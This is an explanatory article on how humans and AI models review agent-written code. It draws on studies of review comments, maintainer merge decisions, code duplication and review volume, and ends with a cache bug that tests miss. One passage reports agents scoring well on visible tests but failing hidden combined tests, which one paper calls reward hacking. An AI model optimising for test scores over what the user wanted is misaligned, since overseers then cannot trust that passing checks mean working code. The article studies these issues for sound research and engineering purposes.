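# Reviewing AI-generated code: what human reviewers find, and what a second AI session or a different model adds

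## What does reviewing an agent's code involve, and who can do it?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it is added to the project's shared code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspection meetings that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, through the patches that open-source developers mailed to one another for comment, to the pull request, which GitHub made popular after launching in 2008. A pull request is a proposed change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The author was a person for most of this history, but is now often a coding agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read, edit and run code on its own. The reviewer may also be a language model.

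### From the request to the merge

A single change illustrates the path. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 113 programming tasks and recorded each run in full. One task concerned cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data such as dictionaries into typed objects. The user wanted partial conversion, which keeps the valid fields of a partly faulty input and reports the errors in the rest. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, made the change using GPT-5.5. Nobody merged the result because this was a benchmark run, but up to the point of review it resembles any other agent's change.

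On an ordinary project, the request would be an issue, an entry in the project's task list. Whoever takes it on opens a branch, a separate line of development where edits don't affect anyone else's work. Anthropic recommends four stages from there in the documentation for its agent, Claude Code: explore the code without changing it, write a plan, implement the plan, then commit the result (save it with a message) and open a pull request.

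An agent makes many decisions partway through its work. In the cattrs run, GPT-5.5 wrote at step 8 that it would build partial conversion as a separate path beside the existing one. Developers can register hooks, which are functions that override the library's normal conversion for a given type. GPT-5.5 wrote that the new path could still call these hooks, which "preserves custom hook behavior", but at that point this was an assumption.

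Anthropic warns that Claude stops when the work looks done, and advises users to give it a check that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test, so that it can keep working until the check passes. GitHub says its agent, Copilot, can run tests and linters (programs that flag suspect code) in its own environment before it uploads anything. Code that passes its tests can still be wrong, especially if it depends on hidden state, which is data that the code reads or changes but that doesn't appear in its inputs or outputs. The project's own automated checks can also be delayed, because by default a person has to approve them before they run on a Copilot pull request, as they may have access to secrets. GitHub acknowledged in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that this slows down finding out whether the tests pass, and let administrators switch the requirement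 off.

The reviewer opens the pull request and finds a title, a description, perhaps a link to the issue, any test results, and the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. Kamalı and colleagues describe three possible outcomes. The reviewer can approve the change, which authorises the merge, reject it, or ask for revisions. If the reviewer asks for revisions, the author adds commits to the same branch and another round of review begins.

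### What the diff leaves out

Even when people wrote all the code, reviewers often weren't told the purpose of a change. Kamalı and colleagues cite one study of 333,001 pull requests in which 34% had an empty description, and another in which 34.3% had no link to an issue. More information can be lost when an agent writes the code, because its run leaves a complete record and the diff preserves almost none of it. The record contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its commands and their output. It shows which options the agent dropped, which tests failed along the way, and which assumptions it revised or never tested.

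In the cattrs case, a reviewing agent with access to the record tested the claim about hooks. It registered a hook that ignores the input and always returns an object with the value 999, then converted an input containing "1". The old path returned 999, but the new path returned 1, so it had bypassed the hook. Since 1 looks like a correct conversion of "1", a reviewer without the coding agent's message would have had little reason to try this case.

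The average benefit is much less striking than the example. Luo and colleagues had the model GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 agent-written implementations and counted how many of 882 reference comments it recovered. A model had generated those comments earlier by comparing each implementation with a held-out solution. The reviewer recovered 23.0% on average with only the diff and the repository, and 25.9% with the full record. The figure rose in only four of the six combinations of coding model and review tool. The reviewers fetched only about a tenth of the record's text. Four other ways of presenting the record, or of telling the reviewer how to use it, brought the average to between 27% and 30%. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the user had asked for, because the record includes the request and the diff-only reviewer got no separate task description.

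Platforms have begun to make the record of an agent's session easier to find. In March 2026 GitHub announced, in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), that each of the agent's commits would link to its log. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, conversations that users sync to their GitHub account stay private unless they share them, according to its *Save, sync, and query session history*. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) objects to attaching the whole conversation to every pull request, because raw logs contain stale conclusions, secrets and irrelevant trial and error, and can be too long for a person to review. Luo's automated reviewers fetched only a small share of the text, which gives some support to the objection about length.

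The reviewer's reasoning can also be missing. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) studied 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, 717 of which were inspected by hand. It found no observable rationale for 33.1% of the rejections, while 15.4% of the merged pull requests had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer, through feedback or direct edits. A merge or rejection alone is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the code.

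### Who can review

The session that wrote the code can also review it. A session is one continuous conversation with a model, and everything in it can influence what the model writes next. When a user asks "did you miss anything?", the conversation still contains the model's plan, its reasons and its announcement of success. Lecture slides from UT Austin call agreeing with what the model already wrote "the easy continuation".

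A fresh session of the same model starts without any of that. Claude Code can launch one as a subagent, a separate session for a single job, which receives only the diff and the review criteria. The UT Austin slides caution that the new context is "not automatically smarter". The model has the same training and may well have the same gaps.

Using a different model is meant to address those gaps. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic built into Copilot's command-line tool, named after programmers' habit of explaining code to a toy duck. If a Claude model is doing the work, the critic may be a GPT model. The critic can read the code but not edit it, and it sorts its objections by severity. The main agent decides what to do with them. GitHub's rationale is that a model from another family (another developer's lineage of models) is less likely to share the author's blind spots,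 which is plausible but isn't a measured result. The arrangement can also fail for more mundane reasons. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a call to a second model isn't a trustworthy review until the system can show that the reviewer received the complete material, gave a usable response and was actually independent. A program exiting without an error doesn't establish any of these.

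A human reviewer is the furthest removed from the agent that wrote the code. A person can know things about the project that are in no file, ask what the requester meant, and answer for the decision. Some people are closer to the agent's work than others, such as the user who requested it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, that user's approval of a Copilot pull request does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it.

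In some repositories, that other reviewer can now be an AI. Copilot also reviews code, but by default it leaves a comment that doesn't count towards the required approvals, according to GitHub's documentation. AI was already reviewing many pull requests by September 2026, when GitHub announced a public preview of an option that makes Copilot's approval count (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default.

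### Context, model and instructions

Moving from a near reviewer to a more distant one usually changes several things at once, and it helps to separate three of them: the context (what the reviewer has in front of it, such as the conversation, the request, the diff or the repository), the model, and the instructions (what to look for and how to answer). Another set of slides from UT Austin pairs each with a weakness of self-checking. The builder's diagnosis anchors its re-check, and a fresh context removes that anchor. A model family's blind spot remains on the second look, but another model may not have it. A helpful tone drifts towards approval, so the instructions should ask for findings rather than praise.

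The instructions can change while the other two stay the same. OpenAI publishes a plugin for calling Codex from inside Claude Code, and the independent blog post *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) lists two review commands, a plain read-only review and an "adversarial" review that challenges design decisions and assumptions. However, Anthropic warns that a model told to look for gaps tends to report some even when the code has none that matter.

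Experiments seldom vary one of the three alone. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for planted errors, defects that someone inserts on purpose, in ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all of them the work of Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving aside a condition that repeated the review in the same conversation, the set-ups were these:

| Reviewer | Has the conversation that produced the work | Has the original request | Model |
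|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | yes | yes | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Fresh session, work only | no | no | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Fresh session (subagent) with request | no | yes | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Another model with request | no | yes | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Another model, work only | no | no | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Comparing the same session with the fresh "work only" session removes both the conversation and the request. Comparing that fresh session with GPT-5.4 plus the request changes the model and adds information. The fairest test of the model compares two "work only" reviewers, but Song points out that even these differ in more than the model. Claude ran inside Claude Code and GPT-5.4 inside Codex CLI, each of which adds its own standing instructions, while the Gemini models had none. A different model may also simply be better or worse,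 in which case the experiment measures ability rather than independence.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held more of this constant. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each review its own drafts and the other's, and gave every reviewer the same prompt with the problem, any starter code and the draft. The two models still ran in different vendors' tools and differed in ability.

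### Comments, rewrites and running the code

Each of Xiang's reviewers had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version, and hidden tests then checked whether it worked. Copilot's code review and the rubber duck agent return comments instead, so the author, human or machine, has to decide which ones to act on. A mistaken rewrite is already in the program, whereas a mistaken comment wastes someone's time but does harm only if the author acts on it.

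Reviewers also differ in whether they may run code. Xiang and colleagues allowed only static review, in which the reviewer reads the code without running it, so that any effect would come from the review itself and not from test results. In the cattrs case, the reviewer ran code and confirmed a suspected bug involving hooks. Results from static experiments are therefore a poor guide to what the same model would catch if it could run code.

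### Scoring a reviewer

For reviewers that comment, the usual measures are precision, recall and F1. Suppose that a piece of code contains five planted errors and a reviewer reports six findings, of which two are right. Precision is the share of findings that are right, 2 out of 6, or 33%. Recall is the share of the errors that the reviewer found, 2 out of 5, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

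F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.33 × 0.40 / (0.33 + 0.40) ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

People use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer that reported 100 findings, including all five errors in the code, would have 100% recall but 5% precision. The ordinary average of the two is 52.5%, but F1 is about 9.5%.

Now suppose that one of the four "wrong" findings describes a real bug that the model made when it first wrote the code. Because nobody planted the bug, it is not on the answer list, and the finding counts as false. The reviewer was right three times out of six but still scores 33%. Song's experiment works this way, with exactly five planted errors in each piece of work, and Song acknowledges the problem. The automatic matching can also err in the reviewer's favour, by crediting a finding that names the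 right line but misdescribes the error. Precision figures from such tests are therefore poor estimates of how often a reviewer is right, and are best used to compare reviewers under the same scoring.

Luo and colleagues did not report precision, reasoning that a comment outside their reference list may still be a valid concern. This avoids counting valid findings as errors, but it leaves unknown how many invalid comments accompanied the correct ones.

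Some reviewers only accept or reject code, so assessing them requires counting both the wrong programs they accept and the correct ones they reject. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each judged 2,180 implementations, half of which were wrong. Seven lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while three strict models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. A test with only wrong programs would have made the strict models look better than they were, and one with only correct programs would have done the same for the lenient models.

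For a reviewer that rewrites the code, the corresponding counts are fixes (failing programs that pass after the review) and regressions (passing programs that fail after it). The change in the number of passing programs is fixes minus regressions, so it can hide both. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts for 116 programming problems in Xiang's experiment, the number of passing programs was 106 before and after the review, but the review had fixed three programs and broken three others.

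## What do human reviewers find wrong with agent-written code, and what do they miss?

Ordinary pull requests come without a list of known errors, so researchers can't calculate a human reviewer's recall on them the way Song did with planted errors. Instead, some classify the comments that reviewers leave, and others ask maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, to judge finished patches. To learn what reviewers miss, researchers need another detector, usually a program that measures things like duplication or complexity.

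### What the comments are about

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted 19,450 inline comments (those attached to particular lines of a diff) on 3,177 pull requests by agents. The pull requests came from the curated part of AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The curated part has 33,596 pull requests, all in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks). The collection runs from January to the start of August 2025, according to *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), so the agents in it are more than a year old.

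To find the themes, Haider and Zimmermann joined all the comments on each pull request into one document and ran a topic-modelling program, which grouped the documents by vocabulary into 49 clusters. They used GPT-5 to help interpret the clusters, identify 42 topics and sort those into 12 themes, starting from a convention for labelling commits. They added a theme for undoing changes and kept one for performance because earlier research had it, although their own clusters didn't show it clearly. They then had Gemma 3, a smaller open model with 12 billion parameters, assign each comment one theme, which produced usable labels for 19,007 comments.

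| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Core implementation: logic, features, functional correctness | 38.5% |
| Restructuring, simplifying, removing redundancy | 14% |
| Documentation and logs | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or restoring something | 10% |
| Testing | over 5% |
| Dependencies, modules and imports | 3.3% |
| Security and reliability | 2.9% |
| Build, configuration and default behaviour | 2.5% |
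| Performance | nearly 1% |
| Automated build and release workflows | 0.6% |
| Command-line tools | rare |

The first theme is much broader than "bugs". Its keywords include "approach", "pattern" and "helper" as well as "logic". The study has no separate theme for fixes, because a fix can concern security, style or tests. A comment that a cached value is out of date would probably be counted under the same theme as a request for an extra feature, so the study can't show how often reviewers notice hidden state or a false assumption.

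To check the model's labels, one of the two authors hand-labelled most of a sample of 571 comments from 100 randomly chosen pull requests. The model picked the same theme for 78.63% of the sample. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average F1 across the themes was 0.78. That's good enough to trust the large gap between the first theme and the others, but not to rank style (10.3%) above undoing (10%).

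The differences between accepted and rejected pull requests are also small. Testing accounted for 6.53% of the comments on rejected pull requests and 5.44% on accepted ones, while documentation accounted for 10.05% and 12.97%. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers are willing to polish a change once its core logic is sound. That seems plausible, but they tested many themes without correcting for the number of comparisons, and gaps of one to three points are small compared with a labelling error rate of about one in five.

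It's also unclear how many of the comments came from people, because Haider and Zimmermann describe no step that removes bots. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also used AIDev and found that most agent pull requests got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviewing of those that did. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) instead found that human comments outnumbered bot comments for most coding agents, and that the two were close for Copilot. The studies may disagree because they counted different accounts and kinds of comment. Either way, bots probably wrote a fair number of the 19,450 comments. Bots also have their own pattern of comments. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 11.8% of bot comments concerned testing and 5.5% refactoring, although that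 study used different categories, so its shares can't be compared directly with those of the 12 themes.

Most agent pull requests have no recorded review comments. The 3,177 pull requests are only about 9.5% of the curated set, and *A Task-Level Evaluation* likewise found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of agent pull requests, and on 98.2% of those from Codex. Someone may have read those changes carefully and merged them without commenting, or may have barely looked.

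The theme study also has no human baseline. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises older research which found that most defects caught in review affect how easy the code is to understand and change, rather than what it visibly does. Many comments about documentation, style and structure are therefore to be expected, whoever wrote the code.

### Patches that pass the tests

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers whether agents' work was good enough. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects in which automated tests decide whether a patch succeeds. The agent patches were by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,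 Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from a model.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They would have merged only 68% of these, so many rejections come from the reviewer's taste or strictness. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

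Maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the agent patches that passed the tests, or about half after the adjustment. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline, though. With 47 patches, a simple calculation puts the 68% baseline anywhere between about 55% and 81%.

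The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. One maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so the gap there could reflect the project's standards or only that maintainer's.

For each patch they rejected, the maintainers chose a main reason: it failed to resolve the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

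So experienced readers find functional faults that tests miss, at least by their own judgement. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. But each agent had only one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which a human contributor would normally get. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the share for current agents could be quite different.

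### Why projects reject or revise agents' work

Rejections in real projects are harder to interpret than METR's, because reviewers don't have to give a reason. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 353 rejected pull requests and found no visible rationale for a third of them. It attributed 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's statement that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons: the pull request was a duplicate, had been replaced by a newer change, had gone inactive, or was only a trial. The proportions varied widely by agent, with workflow reasons accounting for 45.1% of Devin's rejections but 16.8% of Codex's.

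*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports similar results. Its annotators examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that the most common reason for rejection was that reviewers had abandoned them. Problems with the code explained 22% of the rejections, and about three quarters of those were failures in automated builds or tests. Only 2% were due to the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding an edit that a reviewer had asked for.

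Nakashima and colleagues compared 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents with 109 from people, 654 in all. Two annotators independently read each discussion. They found no stated reason for rejecting 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the human ones. Reviewers cited bugs or broken compatibility in rejecting 1.1% of the agents' pull requests and 0.9% of the human ones, and poor design in rejecting 0.9% of the agents' and 5.5% of the human ones.

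That last figure could mean that agents' designs are better, or that reviewers don't bother to argue about design with an agent. The counts are too small to tell which, because 5.5% of 109 pull requests is only six.

Nakashima and colleagues also list seven reasons that appeared only for agents, including excessive size and distrust of AI-generated code. One project owner wrote that he would "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge", but distrust was the main reason in just one pull request. Size was the reason in eight of 545 agent pull requests. If human pull requests had the same rate, a sample of 109 would still contain no such case about one time in five. One of the seven reasons is the category for comments too ambiguous to classify.

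Studies of revisions show more clearly what reviewers want changed. Farrag cites work by Watanabe and colleagues on Claude Code, in which revisions mostly concerned bug fixes, documentation and the project's own standards. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* reports that when reviewers of merged changes stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks and local conventions, and less often repaired core functionality. Someone who knows the project can see that a change doesn't fit it, even if every test passes.

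### Duplicated code and friendly reviewers

Duplicated code is the best candidate for a flaw that reviewers overlook. Suppose an agent writes a function to parse dates when the project already has one. Both functions work, so the tests pass, and the diff shows only the new one. The duplication causes trouble later, when someone fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. Ordinary tools for finding duplicates look for similar text, but a model tends to write the same logic in different words. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model that converts each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar behaviour should get similar vectors. They compared every new function *f* in a pull request with every function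 *g* already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

redundancy score = max over *f* of [ max over *g* of cos(v(*f*), v(*g*)) ]

Here v(*f*) is the vector for *f*, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues used another program to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed, since these look new in a diff. The average score for agents was 0.2867, which is 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people. This difference would not have shown up in simple size measures, since across a larger set of Python projects agents added 23.78 lines on average and people 23.01.

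A score of 0.2867 doesn't mean that 29% of the code was duplicate. Because the score is a maximum, it tends to rise with the number of functions a pull request adds, and Huang and colleagues don't report adjusting for this. They also measured redundancy only in crewAI. Agents may well duplicate more code than people, but the factor of 1.87 may not hold in other repositories.

In the second half of the study, Huang and colleagues examined the reviewers' tone. They collected comments on 3,858 pull requests in popular Python repositories, removed bots' comments, and used a classifier to score the rest for six emotions and neutrality. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's pull requests more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise.

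Huang and colleagues think that reviewers relax because agents' code looks plausible and usually works, and so fail to check whether it duplicates existing code. This could be right, but tone is weak evidence for it. A reviewer can report a duplicate neutrally, as in "We already have a helper for this", and might see little point in getting angry with a program. The study also didn't check whether reviewers of the most redundant changes had mentioned the redundancy, and its emotion classifier was trained on general English, so it may be unreliable on technical remarks.

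In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones. The range of checks they described was largely similar for both. These answers don't fit well with the idea that reviewers are relaxed about AI-written code, though people in a hurry at work may be less careful than they report in a survey.

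Farrag's study comes closer to the missing evidence, because it counts how often reviewers refer to existing code outside the change. In one example, an agent edited the documentation of Arize AI's Phoenix project, and the reviewer recommended a different function, already defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. After removing comments by bots and by the pull request's own author, Farrag matched the names in 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests against the contents of 2,034 repositories. Of these comments, 6.5% named an existing item outside the change. The method misses many references, so the true share is probably higher.

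Such comments were more common in larger repositories, with odds about 35% higher for every tenfold increase in code files (interval 15% to 59%). Human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. If agents duplicate code much more than people do everywhere, reviewers would probably point them to existing code noticeably more often, unless the reviewers were missing the duplication. The result therefore fits the blind-spot explanation, but it also fits the possibility that crewAI is unusual. In addition, a comment pointing to existing code may not be about duplication.

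### Design problems that programs count

Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, can also be used to look for neglected flaws. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such tools on ten whole projects they had generated with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The projects averaged 16,965 lines of code and 114 files. One researcher directed the work feature by feature, tested each feature and asked for corrections, but wrote none of the code by hand.

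The projects mostly worked. Two of the researchers ran them and checked them against the written requirements, and functional correctness averaged 91%. Cursor had drafted those requirements from the researchers' descriptions, and the researchers had reviewed them.

Two analysis tools nevertheless found many design issues. CodeScene reported 1,305, or nearly eight per thousand lines. SonarQube reported 4,805, of which the researchers removed 1,612 as false alarms, leaving 3,193. The most common problems included duplicated code, methods that were too long or complex, poor error handling, and departures from the recommended use of a framework. These problems don't necessarily stop a program from working, but they make it harder to change later, so the Kashif study recommends careful review by experienced developers.

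The false alarms are a reason to treat these counts with caution. For example, SonarQube flagged underscores in class names in a WordPress plugin, although WordPress recommends them there. Many of the remaining issues were repeats, and the researchers reduced all 3,193 to 142 patterns. The study shows that working agent code can contain many design flaws. It doesn't show that people would have produced fewer, because it had no human-written projects for comparison. It also didn't measure whether a human reviewer would have noticed the flaws.

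CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) does compare AI-co-authored code with human code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 co-authored by AI and 150 supposedly written by people alone. It reports 10.83 issues per AI-co-authored pull request and 6.45 per human one. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common with AI, gaps in error handling nearly twice as common, and readability problems more than three times as common.

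CodeRabbit looked for signs that an AI had co-authored a pull request and assumed that the rest were human work, though it admits it could not guarantee this. Unmarked AI code in the human group would probably shrink the difference between the groups. Pull request size could exaggerate the difference, because CodeRabbit's counts are per pull request and its announcement mentions no adjustment for the number of lines. Earlier research cited by Nakashima and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were larger than people's.

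The announcement also doesn't say who or what counted the issues. It mentions only the company's "structured issue taxonomy", so the company's own software, which the announcement recommends as a remedy, may have counted them. A factor of 1.7 is believable, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a vendor that didn't disclose who or what did the counting.

### How volume limits attention

Reviewers can only find problems if they have time to look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026 the company had roughly met that goal and was labelling about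 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, from silent approvals. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before.

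In absolute numbers, with 3.1 times the volume, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Each reviewer seems to have had a roughly fixed amount of attention to give, and most of the additional code went through without it.

The merge rate stayed essentially flat, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-authored work. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim more because these measures miss unnoticed defects, outages and code that is becoming hard to maintain. Duplicated code would not affect the measures for a long time.

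When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments after the goal was set and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were no less likely to get a human review. The decline in attention therefore seems to come from the total volume of code to review, not from reviewers approving AI-labelled code without scrutiny. The study covered a single company with generous budgets and strong pressure to use AI, so other firms may see a smaller shift.

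*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations and found that about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For a group of heavily automated contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

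### Which flaws come to light, and how

None of these studies planted errors in agents' pull requests and counted how many a human reviewer found. The last column below is therefore mostly an inference from how each flaw was discovered.

| Flaw | Evidence | What tends to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Build or test failure | 99 of 600 rejected pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | Tests and automated checks |
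| The change doesn't properly solve the problem | METR's maintainers refused some test-passing patches for this | Tests catch part of it; a reader who knows the project catches more |
| Damage to other code | Also among the reasons for refusal in METR's study | Tests, if they cover the affected code; otherwise a knowledgeable reader |
| Poor style, or departure from project conventions | 10.3% of comments in Haider and Zimmermann; refusals on quality in METR's study | A reader; formatting tools for the simpler cases |
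| Missing tests or documentation | Over 5% and 11.4% of comments in Haider and Zimmermann, though these themes also cover other remarks | A reader |
| Change too large to review | Eight of 545 rejected agent pull requests in Nakashima and colleagues | A reader, at a glance |
| Duplicated logic | Higher redundancy in one repository in Huang and colleagues; a common issue in Kashif and colleagues | Often neither; a reader who knows the existing code, or a duplication detector |
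| Long or overcomplicated methods | Among the most common issues in Kashif and colleagues | A reader or static analysis; tests don't |
| Poor error handling | A common issue in Kashif and colleagues; nearly twice as frequent with AI according to CodeRabbit | A reader; tests only if they trigger the error |
| Security weakness | 2.9% of comments in Haider and Zimmermann, in a theme that includes reliability | A reader with the right expertise; ordinary tests seldom do |
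| Hidden state or an untested assumption | The bypassed hook in the cattrs run; no theme of its own in Haider and Zimmermann | Often neither, unless someone suspects the assumption and runs a case against it |

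## How do hidden state and wrong assumptions get past the tests?

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Bugs caused by hidden state usually get past tests because no test creates the conditions in which they appear. Wrong assumptions get past when the expected value is based on the same mistake as the code. Haider and Zimmermann's counts of comment themes don't show how often human reviewers catch either kind of bug.

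### A cache with an incomplete key

Suppose a shop sells a lamp for 90 euros or 100 dollars. Looking up a price is slow, so an agent adds a cache, which stores earlier answers for reuse:

```python
_cache = {}

def price(product, currency):
    if product not in _cache:
        _cache[product] = look_up(product, currency)
    return _cache[product]
```

The cache is a dictionary that stores each price under a key, and the key is the product alone. When a customer asks for the lamp's price in euros, the function finds nothing under "lamp", so it looks up the price, stores 90 and returns it. When the next customer asks for the price in dollars, the function finds 90 under "lamp" and returns that instead of 100. Nothing crashes, and 90 is a believable price for a lamp.

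The agent also writes tests:

```python
def setup_function():
    _cache.clear()

def test_euros():
    assert price("lamp", "EUR") == 90

def test_dollars():
    assert price("lamp", "USD") == 100
```

Pytest runs `setup_function` before each test, so each one starts with an empty cache and both pass. Emptying the cache is normally good practice because it stops one test from affecting another. If the cache weren't emptied, the dollar test would pass on its own but fail after the euro test. That failure looks like the result of a badly written test, and an agent that tried to fix it by clearing the cache would remove the only sign of the bug.

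A coverage report, which shows how much of the code the tests ran, might not help either, because these two tests run every line of the function. Only a stricter branch coverage report would show that no test looked up a price already in the cache.

A reviewer could expose the bug by asking, "What does the price depend on that isn't in the key?" The obvious answer is the currency, and it suggests a test with two calls in a row:

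```python
def test_two_currencies():
    assert price("lamp", "EUR") == 90
    assert price("lamp", "USD") == 100
```

This test fails because the second call returns 90. Storing each price under `(product, currency)` fixes it. Asking the same question may also reveal that the program never empties the cache, even though prices change over time.

Larger programs have many more places where parts that work separately can fail together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, the visible tests covered selecting, joining and grouping data one at a time, and a hidden test might use all three in one query. The written specification required every combination.

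Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests with each of the three search strategies used to direct its attempts. One cause was features that worked alone but failed to share state. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

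Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", meaning that an agent optimises the test score at the expense of what the user wanted. The term seems too strong for many of these cases, since an honest attempt with a poor overall design would leave the same gap. Either way, a reviewer can tell little about whether features work together from a full set of passing tests for the separate features.

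### Three defects that raised no error

GitHub's announcement of the rubber duck agent describes three defects that this critic found in agents' work on two open-source projects. It gives only a sentence or two on each and shows no code, so readers have to infer some of how the defects worked.

One bug was in a proposed scheduler for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The scheduler would have started and then exited immediately without running any jobs. In an asynchronous program, starting a scheduler often just registers the jobs and returns. Something else has to keep the program running until the jobs are due, or the program reaches its last line and ends normally.

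The hidden state was how long the program would stay running, which isn't part of any function's inputs or outputs. No error appeared because a program that exits early looks like one that finished its work. Tests that called each job directly could have passed, and so could a test that checked whether the scheduler started. To catch the bug, a reviewer had to know that starting the scheduler doesn't wait for the jobs, and then look for whatever keeps the program running. Even with this fixed, one of the jobs would never have finished because it was an infinite loop.

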